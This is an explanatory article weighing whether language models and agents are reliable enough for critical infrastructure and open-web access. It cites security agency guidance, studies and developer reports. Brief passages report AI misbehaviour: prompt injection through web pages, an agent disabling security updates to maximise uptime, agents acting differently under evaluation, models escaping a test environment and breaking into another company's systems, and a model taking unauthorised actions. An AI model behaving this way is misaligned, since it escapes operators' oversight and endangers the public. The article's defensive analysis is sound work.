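# The reliability of language models for critical infrastructure and open-internet access

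## What is being asked: models, roles and kinds of access

Language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have connected language models to search engines, email accounts and programming tools, and some operators of power stations and waterworks have begun to use them too. Engineers, regulators and AI developers disagree about how much further this should go, and whether today's models are reliable enough to run parts of critical infrastructure or to act unsupervised on the open internet.

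Whether language models are reliable enough for critical infrastructure has no single yes-or-no answer, because the same model can look up a page in a pump manual or, with different software around it, start the pump.

### From model to agent

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the whole text back into the model. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. One different word early in an answer can also change the rest, since the model computes each new set of probabilities from all the text so far.

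Engineers can make the draw more or less random through a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives "close" a probability of 90 per cent and "open" 10 per cent, then at a temperature of 1, "open" comes up 10 per cent of the time. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a temperature of 0.8 for an early web-browsing model, and at that setting "open" would come up about 6 per cent of the time. Near zero, the software picks the most likely piece almost every time. Two runs can still differ, because computers round their numbers and the rounding can vary from run to run. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate, so if the most likely answer is wrong, the model will give it almost every time.

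A model on its own only outputs text. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that this text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides that process into two parts. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input. The scaffold is further software that gives the model tools, memory and access to other services. The model, harness and scaffold together make an agent, provided that they run in a loop of planning a step, taking it and observing the outcome.

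Someone might ask an agent why a server has become slow. The model writes a command that lists the running programs, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the model's text. The model then writes another command based on that result. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. The loop lets an agent recover from a failed attempt, but an early mistake can also affect every later step.

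### Capability and reliability

Two old cars each start nine mornings in ten, but a nurse on early shifts could plan around only one of them. That car fails only in frost, so the nurse can check the forecast and take the bus when frost is due. The other fails in no pattern that anybody can find.

What the cars share is capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time, and which testers usually report as an average success rate. They differ in reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that an average cannot tell predictable failure from random failure, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. From aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, they take four properties to measure separately:

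- consistency, or behaving the same way when the same task comes round again;
- robustness, or holding up when someone rewords the request or a tool times out;
- predictability, or signalling when failure is likely;
- safety, in the narrow sense of keeping the harm small when something does go wrong.

Their score for consistent outcomes shows how much this differs from an average. They run the agent several times on each task and compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate on that task. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. If frosty and mild mornings count as separate tasks, the car that fails only in frost scores 1 on both. The erratic car, which has a *p* of 0.9 in any weather, scores 0.64.

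A car that never starts would also score 1, so reliability is not a measure of capability, and a buyer needs to know both. A simple system, such as a thermostat, may be highly reliable within narrow limits, while a more capable one may not be. Rabanser and colleagues also measure reliability only under natural variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attack. Power grid operators and anyone who gives an agent access to the open web have to account for attacks as well.

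### Critical infrastructure and its layers

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would harm a whole society, such as power, water, transport, communications, finance and health care. US law has used a similar definition since 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The legal definition covers physical or virtual systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The US government currently recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

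The label "critical infrastructure" is applied loosely. When the Department of Homeland Security tried to list the assets that qualified, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and its inspector general found petting zoos and water parks listed alongside dams and nuclear plants. Even at a waterworks, much of the work is ordinary office work. Knowing that a utility "uses AI" is therefore of very little use without knowing which tasks and systems the AI is involved in.

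For engineers, the important distinction is between office computing and operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that sense and control physical equipment. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, many of the differences between the two arise because OT programs act directly on the physical world. A faulty control program can flood a street, for example. NIST distinguishes three ways of running such equipment. In an open loop, fixed settings determine the output, as with a sprinkler on a timer. In a closed loop, the system measures its own output and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. In manual mode, people do everything.

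The Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme for ordering industrial networks, arranges all this in levels. In a waterworks they might look as follows.

Level 0 is the field equipment, such as a chlorine probe in the pipe and a pump that doses the chlorine. Level 1 is a local controller, a small rugged computer that reads the probe and adjusts the pump. Level 2 is the supervisory system for that one process, with screens where an operator watches the chlorine reading and changes the target. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings that staff can use to plan maintenance. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks, where people handle purchasing, reports and email.

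In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries used this scheme to describe where AI is now used, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3. These models learn from past measurements to forecast a value or classify a case, and they usually don't write prose. At level 1, some controllers run small predictive models that detect anomalies or help to hold equipment in a safe state. At level 2, models check the supervisory data for early signs of trouble, and at level 3, they forecast which machines will need repair.

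The agencies place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they help with business processes and may work on data that the operator has exported from the control network. This describes common practice, and no technical barrier enforces it. The same agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. A mistake at these higher levels can still cause harm, because an engineer who reads a wrong summary in the office at level 4 can then change a setting at level 2.

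### Three roles

What that engineer does with the summary depends on the model's role, and three roles cover most cases.

In an advisory role, the model produces an answer, a forecast or a draft, and a person decides what to do about it. With action after approval, the model prepares a specific step, such as a new chlorine target, and the software carries it out only once someone has agreed. With unattended action, the software carries out the step without waiting for approval. CISA and its partners similarly distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. They warn that with active AI, a problem can grow before operators know about it.

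Software can enforce these roles separately from limits on what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two independent settings for Codex, the company's programming agent. The sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. A user can turn off all approval requests and still restrict the agent to reading files. A user can also remove both the sandbox and the approvals with a single option, "yolo" for short, which OpenAI labels dangerous.

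"Approval" can mean that one model approved another model's request, so each use of the term needs checking. Codex users, for example, can have a reviewer agent answer eligible requests instead of answering them personally.

### How models reached the web, and how far they reach

The first language models answered only from their training data, which became outdated. In July 2021 *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) described a Facebook chat model that wrote its own search queries and based its replies on the results. Facebook's BlenderBot 2 worked this way, but its predecessor could not use the internet (*Learning New Skills after Deployment*, 2022). That December OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only browser to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, taking up to 100 actions per question in the tests. Nakano and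 colleagues judged the risk very low because the model could do so little, and argued that the burden of proof for web access should rise as models became more capable. In March 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browser, a tool for running code, and plugins from companies such as Expedia and Instacart. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023), this put it on par with Microsoft's Bing, which already had web access.

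Those 2023 tools differed greatly in what they allowed, and the differences still mark out three grades of open-internet access.

**Reading pages.** ChatGPT's first browser could fetch pages but could not submit forms, which OpenAI said reduced some risks without eliminating them. Anyone can publish a web page containing text that the model may treat as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. By default, Codex searches a stored index of the web instead of live pages. This reduces exposure to such attacks, but OpenAI still tells users to distrust the results.

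**Acting through a user's accounts.** Here the agent can book, buy, send, post or delete in the user's name. Other people see that name on the action, so they may have no way to tell that an agent took it. The WebGPT paper warned early on that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training might then reward it for doing so.

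**Running programs with a network connection.** A program can contact many sites, send data out and download more programs, all without a browser. OpenAI's 2023 code tool ran without internet access, and the company's *Codex system card* listed the lack of a network connection as a safeguard against both misuse and coding mistakes. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog that Codex users could now turn on internet access. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, it stays off by default for the agent's own work, and users who enable it can allow a list of named sites or the entire web. They can also block request types meant for sending data. OpenAI lists risks including stolen code, leaked passwords or keys, and malicious software.

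### Why role and access belong together

CISA and its partners describe a fictional case in which an AI system uses an industrial generator's records to predict failures 30 days ahead. The risk they list is that the company replaces equipment too early. Suppose a language-model agent did this job every night, unattended, with a read-only copy of the data and no network connection, and left a list for the maintenance crew. An error might lead the crew to replace a part unnecessarily. It might also mean a missed warning, which the company could survive if it had kept up its ordinary inspections.

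The same model poses more risks when it has more access. If the agent can read suppliers' pages on the live web, outsiders can influence what it puts on the list. If it can also order parts through the company's purchasing account, it can spend money based on a wrong forecast.

Guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency) and five partner agencies describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches on a company's devices. The agent can write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, deleting the evidence of who came through the firewall.

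Both agents work unattended, and both could run on the same model with the same average score. A 95 per cent success rate might be ample for the generator list but dangerously low for the patches. The patching agent's owner could make it safer without waiting for a better model. An administrator who had to approve each step could reject the request about the logs, and an agent without permission to alter the logs could not delete them, no matter who asked.

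## The case for keeping language models out of critical roles

Taking permissions away from the patching agent makes it safer, but some jobs can't be done without permission to take the dangerous action. A model that decides when to open a relief valve, for example, has to be able to open it. Some safety engineers, security agencies and researchers want operators to keep language models out of such roles until somebody has shown that the models are safe enough.

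Safety engineers at the University of York say it could be "extremely dangerous" to let generative AI, which includes language models, directly control hospital treatment or the movements of a car. Safety would then depend on a technology "for which we have almost none of the guarantees" that engineers expect of safety-critical software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, goes further and writes that "regardless of oversight levels" language models fall far short of the reliability that defence and safety-critical systems have long had to show. Her position is also the title of an interview with her by Weihe, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*.

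Some developers agree that language models should be kept out of particular roles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in February 2026 that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though it added that they may one day prove critical to national defence. OpenAI forbids users of its ChatGPT agent from automating decisions in the management of critical infrastructure without human involvement. A usage rule is weaker evidence than a test result, since a company may also write one to limit its liability. Still, neither company was offering its product for unattended use in these roles.

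### What can go wrong in a control room

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners contains the most detailed list of risks for industrial sites. Several of the ten risks in its table do not involve attackers.

One risk is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions at the plant move away from those in its training data. If a waterworks switches from a reservoir to a river, a model that learned to forecast chlorine demand from reservoir water may become less accurate, even though the model itself has not changed. Another risk is that engineers often cannot tell why a model produced a given output, so they take longer to find the fault and get the plant running again. Researchers are developing tools to explain model outputs, but the agencies consider it an open question whether these would be good enough for operational technology.

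False alarms are a risk even with an accurate model, so the agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps a day, one of which is failing. It catches 99 per cent of failing pumps and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy ones. On an average day it will raise about ten false alarms along with the one true alarm, and a crew that keeps finding healthy pumps may respond more slowly to the failing one.

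Staff who rely on a model can also lose the skill to run the equipment by hand, which they will need when the model fails. The agencies recommend practice in checking the model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the operator's own senses. The York engineers see a similar danger in using models to draw fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Much of the benefit comes from what engineers learn about the system while drawing, and nobody can tell from the finished diagram how much they learned. If a model draws the tree, the engineers may not gain that understanding. The York group recommends great caution but does not rule out using models for this work.

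The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, meaning that it produces plausible but false answers. They also expect automated decisions to link a plant's actions more closely, so that one failure can more easily set off others.

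Their engineering advice assumes that the AI will sometimes fail. Operators should push data out of the control network to the AI system, preferably through a one-way transfer, and give the system no standing connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI has no open path to the pumps. Operators should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and plan in advance how to bypass the AI. Lee (2026), the head of Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks, gives another reason for keeping that fallback in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*: a downturn in the AI market might make a supplier's product unavailable overnight. Manual control will only help in that case if the staff have kept their skills.

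All of this advice is voluntary. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have tiny security budgets and no dedicated security staff. Such a utility may have nobody to object when executives want to install something new.

### What agents add

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom sorted the risks of agents built on language models into five groups in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

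**Privilege** risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step.

The software might be designed or configured to check an agent's permissions only at start-up, so the agent can keep using access that it should have lost.

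An agent may reach its goal in a way that nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.

When several agents work together, one may output a fabricated claim and the next may treat it as fact. A small fault in how they hand over work can also keep them replanning until the system runs out of resources.

**Accountability.** If a chain of agents approves a wrong payment, investigators may be unable to find out which agent or design choice caused it.

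Security teams already have ways to fix excessive access and outdated permissions, which also occur in ordinary software. Unintended behaviour is harder to deal with, partly because agents may act differently during evaluations, according to the agencies. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in real use.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggest considering whether the organisation could drop the process. They also advise that, while standards and tests for agents remain immature, organisations should plan for agents to behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

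In practice, this means a person approves actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The software should also hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it, which would have stopped the insider who asked the patching agent to clean up the firewall logs.

The agencies say at the start of the same document that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". So some organisations had already gone beyond low-risk tasks when the advice came out.

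### The argument step by step

The engineers, agencies and researchers on this side write about different systems, and none of them sets out the whole reasoning in one place. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. In a critical role, a model's failures may be rare, but some of them will be grave.
2. Tests before deployment do not cover many of the situations in which grave failures happen.
3. Nobody can undo some of the resulting harm.
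4. Anyone who wants to expose other people to such a risk must first show that it is acceptably small.
5. Nobody has yet shown this for language models in critical roles.
6. Operators should therefore keep language models out of those roles for now.

How serious a failure is depends more on the model's role than on the model itself. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares a bank with a utility. A model failure at the bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at the utility might cut off power or water. An error rate that the bank can tolerate may be far too high for the utility.

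People disagree about how far this reasoning extends. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* applies it to paperwork, arguing that the US government should ban generative AI from the licensing of nuclear plants because even minute errors can compromise safety thresholds and lead to catastrophe. An error in a licensing document can lead to a flaw in the reactor. But some of the evidence the institute cites comes from a benchmark of short factual questions, and a model's score on those does not show how many of its errors would go undetected in a licensing review.

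The claim about tests rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 runs. If its developers test it 1,000 times, they have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the mistake (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.905). If a utility then runs the agent 1,000 times a day, the mistake will occur about once every ten days.

Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the work. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that they often will not, at least for AI that acts through physical machines. Such systems can handle uncertainty that fits the statistics of their training data, but they struggle with crises and cascading failures that depart from those statistics. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a power line shuts down and overloads its neighbours. A model may then face readings unlike any it has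 learned from, just when a mistake would do the most damage. The paper makes this argument without an experiment, and it favours bounded autonomy rather than a ban. The six agencies reach a similar view of agent security. They say existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

Irreversible harm includes dependence on AI as well as obvious cases such as an injured patient. Pendleton and colleagues recall that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They see the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. Their remedies are urgent because removing or fixing AI may cost too much once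 operators have built it into their systems.

The comparison is a good argument for securing systems before connecting them, but a weaker one for not connecting them at all, since utilities also gained from the internet. Pendleton and colleagues likewise want measures that make AI in infrastructure more resilient, and they expect the country to benefit if operators adopt these measures in time.

An old principle in engineering puts the burden of proof on those who want to use a new technology, so language models should stay out of critical roles until they are shown to be reliable. For AI, this principle is stated most directly in work on weapons. In *The AI Danger In the Making*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society points out that every major technology in a weapons system requires rigorous testing before use, and it sees no reason to exempt AI. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative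 AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a moratorium until hallucinations "can be successfully modeled and predicted". The same reasoning applies to a language model controlling a chlorine pump, where an error could also kill.

However, Cummings's condition may be stricter than necessary. Society lets people run power stations even though nobody can predict when a particular worker will make a mistake. An operator needs to know how often the whole system, including its alarms, limits and backups, will fail dangerously. A model with unpredictable errors could be acceptable if other equipment reliably caught them. Safety would then depend on that equipment, which is close to what the agencies recommend.

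The argument assumes that nobody has yet shown a model to be safe enough for a critical role. This premise is the most likely to change, because models improve within months. Once someone shows that a model is safe enough for a particular role, the argument no longer applies to that role. Better average scores would not be sufficient, because, as Rabanser and colleagues object, an average can hide a serious error, such as a deleted file, among minor ones, such as formatting slips.

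### What refusal costs

The main objection to this argument is that a utility that holds off on using a model also causes irreversible harm if the model could have prevented a blackout or an accident. Demanding proof while counting only the model's failures ignores the failures of the people and equipment it would replace.

This objection is strongest in security. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that US Department of Energy officials find AI helpful for locating weaknesses in the grid and modelling how critical systems depend on one another. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes a more urgent case in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which followed four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It reports that attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers faster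 than traditional defences can respond, and it calls for the US government to help operators defend themselves with AI. Mussington, a fellow of the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, asks whether organisations can keep putting off "governed adoption" when their adversaries are not waiting.

The agencies can reply that they never asked anyone to refuse AI. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice in response to an OpenAI test in which models left their testing environment and broke into another company's systems. The usual safeguards had been deliberately switched off for the test. The directorate still called agents a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. It advised them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to give agents more autonomy only as confidence grows and assurance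 measures mature.

The December guidance also allows considerable use of AI. It accepts language models on business networks, and engineers can put a predictive model's maintenance recommendations through their usual process for approving changes. The agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they do not forbid it. Their near-absolute warning is against letting systems such as language models make safety decisions.

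At a waterworks, a language model could search the manuals, summarise last month's chlorine readings and draft a proposal for a new chlorine target. An engineer would decide on the target, and a conventional controller with fixed limits would dose the chlorine. The utility would get much of the model's benefit without ever relying on it as the last safeguard against an overdose.

Khlaaf doubts that such a division protects people as well as it seems to. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions, a tendency called automation bias, and a person who approves everything adds little safety. She argues that if models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for the systems that advise soldiers on what to attack. That does not strictly follow, because a reviewer makes the system safer to the extent that they catch its errors.

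The agencies' compromise is harder to apply to urgent decisions. An engineer can spend an hour on a chlorine target, but a defender may have only minutes to cut off an attacker and could lose them waiting for approval. For these cases, the agencies would give an agent more autonomy in stages as it shows it is reliable. Neither the May guidance nor the July advice specifies how reliable an agent must be to reach the next stage.

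## The case for deploying them now

There are two separate arguments for using language models now instead of waiting for proof that they are reliable. The first, for bounded use, is that a plant can use an unreliable model as long as other software limits what the model can do. The second, for broad deployment, is that developers learn how to make models safe by releasing them and watching what goes wrong. A water company could accept the first argument and put a model behind strict limits, but still object to having its customers serve as test subjects.

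### Limits around a pump

Suppose a waterworks uses pumps to fill a hilltop tank that holds about six hours of water for the town. A conventional controller starts the pumps when the level is low and stops them when it is high. A language model might save money by also reading the weather forecast, electricity prices and the maintenance crew's notes, and proposing a pump speed every hour. A bad proposal could empty the tank, overfill it or put too much pressure on an old pipe.

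The simplest limit is read-only access. The model receives a copy of the readings and proposes a speed in a report, and an engineer sets that speed if they agree. Some companies already work this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes bug reports for engineers to review but cannot change the live system. The drawback at the waterworks is that someone has to be there to read the report, even at night.

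If the company wants the model to set the pump speed directly, it can allow the model only one action, sending a message with a pump number and a speed. Software between the model and the pumps discards everything else, including commands to open a valve, silence an alarm or delete a log. A list of forbidden actions would be weaker, because someone would have to think of every harmful command in advance.

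Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, says that allow-lists and sandboxes cover many of its agent's commands. A second model reviews a small share of actions and decides whether to allow them. That model is less predictable than a list, so Cursor runs the same cases repeatedly to find any that the model sometimes allows and sometimes blocks.

An allowed message can still contain a bad number, so a range check might accept only speeds between 30 and 80 per cent of the maximum, and changes of no more than 5 percentage points an hour. If a proposal fails the check, the conventional controller takes over. The check should get the tank level directly from the sensor, because a model that has misread the level may also report it wrongly.

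Checking each proposal separately is not enough. Ten permitted increases of 5 points would take the pump from 30 to 80 per cent in ten hours, which might overfill the tank. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where each step can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. A separate cut-off that stops the pump at a certain tank level would work regardless of the steps that led there.

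The company should also prefer reversible steps. An operator can undo a change in pump speed but not a burst pipe. The software can save the last good setting and return to it if the pressure or tank level leaves its normal range, as long as it detects the problem before damage occurs. There are hours to react when a pump runs too slowly, but a sudden change of speed can send a pressure surge through a pipe within seconds. The motor's own electronics should therefore make every change gradually, whatever the model proposes. The company could also test each proposal in a computer simulation of the pipes first. Similarly, in the study by Pan and colleagues, several teams whose agents could alter files or settings ran the agents' work through fixed checks in a sandbox before it reached the live system.

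The agent should have its own login and not borrow an engineer's. If its account can only read the tank data and send speed messages, a thief who steals the password cannot use it to read the company's email. The log will also show which changes came from the agent, and an administrator can close the account without locking out any staff. One team told Pan and colleagues that its agent had the same permissions as whoever was using it. This prevents a junior employee from reaching restricted data through the agent, but an agent working for the chief engineer would have far more access than it needs to set a pump speed.

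Finally, staff need a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the agent's own software, such as a switch that cuts the link between its server and the pumps. OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That would be fast enough for a tank that takes hours to empty, but much too slow for a pressure surge. Stopping the model also leaves the pump running at the last speed it received, so the switch must return the pump to the conventional controller.

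### Failures that nobody listed

These limits could make even a fairly poor model acceptable. Suppose one in 1,000 of its proposals is dangerous, and the checks miss one in 1,000 of the dangerous ones. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a dangerous setting will reach the pump once in a million proposals, or about once in 114 years at one proposal an hour.

The two kinds of failure may well be related, though. Suppose repair crews at this waterworks often close valves, and nobody thought to connect the valve positions to the checks. A pump speed of 70 per cent is within the permitted range, but it would overload the pipe if the wrong valve were closed. If all the model's dangerous proposals come from overlooking closed valves, the checks will miss every one of them, and a dangerous setting will reach the pump once in 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks.

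Adding valve positions to the checks would solve this problem but not the ones nobody has thought of. A better approach is to ask what would happen if a saboteur chose the worst speed that the limits allow, hour after hour. If the relief valve and the tank cut-off would still keep everyone safe, the engineers can rely on their knowledge of the pumps and pipes, which they understand far better than the model, instead of having to predict how the model will fail.

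Limits strict enough to pass this test may leave the model with little to do. If only speeds between 48 and 52 per cent are safe in every situation, the company may as well keep its conventional controller. Bounded use is most attractive where a wide range of actions is safe but some are much better than others, for example when the pumps could run at any time of night and electricity is cheapest at four o'clock.

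The limits can also be faulty. Anthropic points out that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model if its harness is poorly configured or one of its tools is too permissive. A utility with no security staff may struggle to set up six kinds of limit correctly and keep them up to date.

Limits are much harder to write for an agent on the open internet. Software can check whether a pump speed is between 30 and 80 per cent, but it has no such scale for the harm in an email or a forum post. The organisation also has less control. Reid and colleagues compare agents inside one organisation, agents on a platform with shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A company that runs all the agents in its claims department can change or stop any of them. On the open internet, its agents will meet other people's agents, and many of the useful controls depend on shared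 public infrastructure. Even a read-only agent may encounter hostile pages and needs separate defences against them.

### What companies do in practice

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the interviews and on 86 systems from the survey that were in regular use or on trial. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields.

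Most teams gave their agents little freedom. Among the 60 systems with available figures, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approval requests for doctors always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order. It completes each task by itself but cannot choose to do a different one. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

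Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability for control. The teams had access to good models, since 17 of the 20 used commercial ones and many chose the most powerful they could get. But a more capable model did not always improve the product, and some teams kept an old model because the new one broke the instructions and tests they had built around the old one. A water company that buys a model from an outside supplier could face the same choice each time the supplier updates it.

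The teams also chose tasks that did not need fast responses. Two thirds of the systems for which Pan and colleagues had figures could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the interviewed teams ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. An hourly pump proposal would fit this pattern, unlike the task of cutting off an attacker within seconds.

The study is good evidence that bounded use is practical, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. Pan and colleagues looked for successful deployments, partly through their own professional contacts, so they learned little about companies that tried agents and gave up. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks with known answers. The teams also put output quality ahead of security, and often relied on limits such as read-only access for security as well.

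Companies may have loosened these limits since then, because the length of tasks models can complete has grown rapidly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that its programming agent, Claude Code, was already working on its own for longer. If the 2025 systems were reliable enough to use because of these limits, their record is weak evidence of how reliable agents with fewer limits would be.

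### The model as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should contain every advanced model they use, however good its supplier says it is. Engineers cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), as they could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code. Yet companies give these models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. In Nadella's view, a supplier's assurances do not relieve the company of responsibility for what happens.

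Nadella therefore wants companies to treat models as they treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control without being malicious. Companies already give these employees an identity, restrict their access and log what they do. For models, he would "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

This means keeping the controls outside the model. Nadella cites a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. At the waterworks, the range check would be ordinary software running on a computer that the agent cannot log in to. Nadella recommends using models to test one another, but warns against "nested black boxes", in which one model watches another inside software that nobody understands. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task,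 and the company should keep tamper-proof records that people can read.

The comparison with employees is useful for deciding who gets access to what, but it understates two dangers. An agent can take thousands of actions before anyone reads the log, so a weekly review that might catch a dishonest clerk could come too late. And if 50 waterworks use the same model, they may all make the same mistake during the same storm, whereas 50 careless engineers would probably make different mistakes on different days. Nadella's advice that no important outcome should depend on a single model addresses part of this problem, but only if the models fail in different ways.

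Microsoft sells both AI and security software, so it benefits if customers buy models and tools to contain them. The argument is still sound, because a company that follows Nadella's advice will rely less on any supplier's claims. The essay contains principles but no test results, so it does not show how often contained models still cause harm.

### Learning from release

Developers are the strongest advocates of broad deployment. OpenAI once held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, so it treated each earlier system with great caution, as practice for that moment. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and holds that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because developers can learn from each system how to make the next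 one safe. Releasing them one at a time, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, is also meant to give society time to adapt and to bring the benefits to people sooner.

In its July 2026 account, the company puts more weight on precautions. It writes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

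OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model took unauthorised actions of kinds that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later reported that it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

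This supports the claim that real use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for broad release, because OpenAI found the faults while only its own staff had access and the company could stop the model at any time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a similar order, with isolated research first, then monitored use inside the company, and only then release to the public.

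Wider use exposes rare faults quickly. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 runs and ten utilities each run it 1,000 times a day, the mistake has a 63 per cent chance of occurring on the first day and a 99.9 per cent chance of occurring within a week. But the utilities discover the mistake only when it happens, so this is a reasonable way to learn only if the first few mistakes do little harm. That is usually true of a chatbot's wrong answers but not of burst water mains, especially if ten burst on the same day.

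Someone also has to notice the mistake and report it. Programming agents get quick feedback, because a faulty program often fails its tests. The team behind the insurance agent learned that something was wrong only after financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. A pump agent might slowly wear out a bearing for months before anyone noticed.

Even when a company notices a failure, it may prefer to keep quiet. Nadella wants companies to tell the people affected promptly and to share with the industry which controls failed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, describes giving four outside organisations access to evaluate the company's models and safeguards, under rules that cover publication and disclosure. These evaluations may reveal a developer's own failures, but a utility's near miss with a pump agent would need a separate reporting system.

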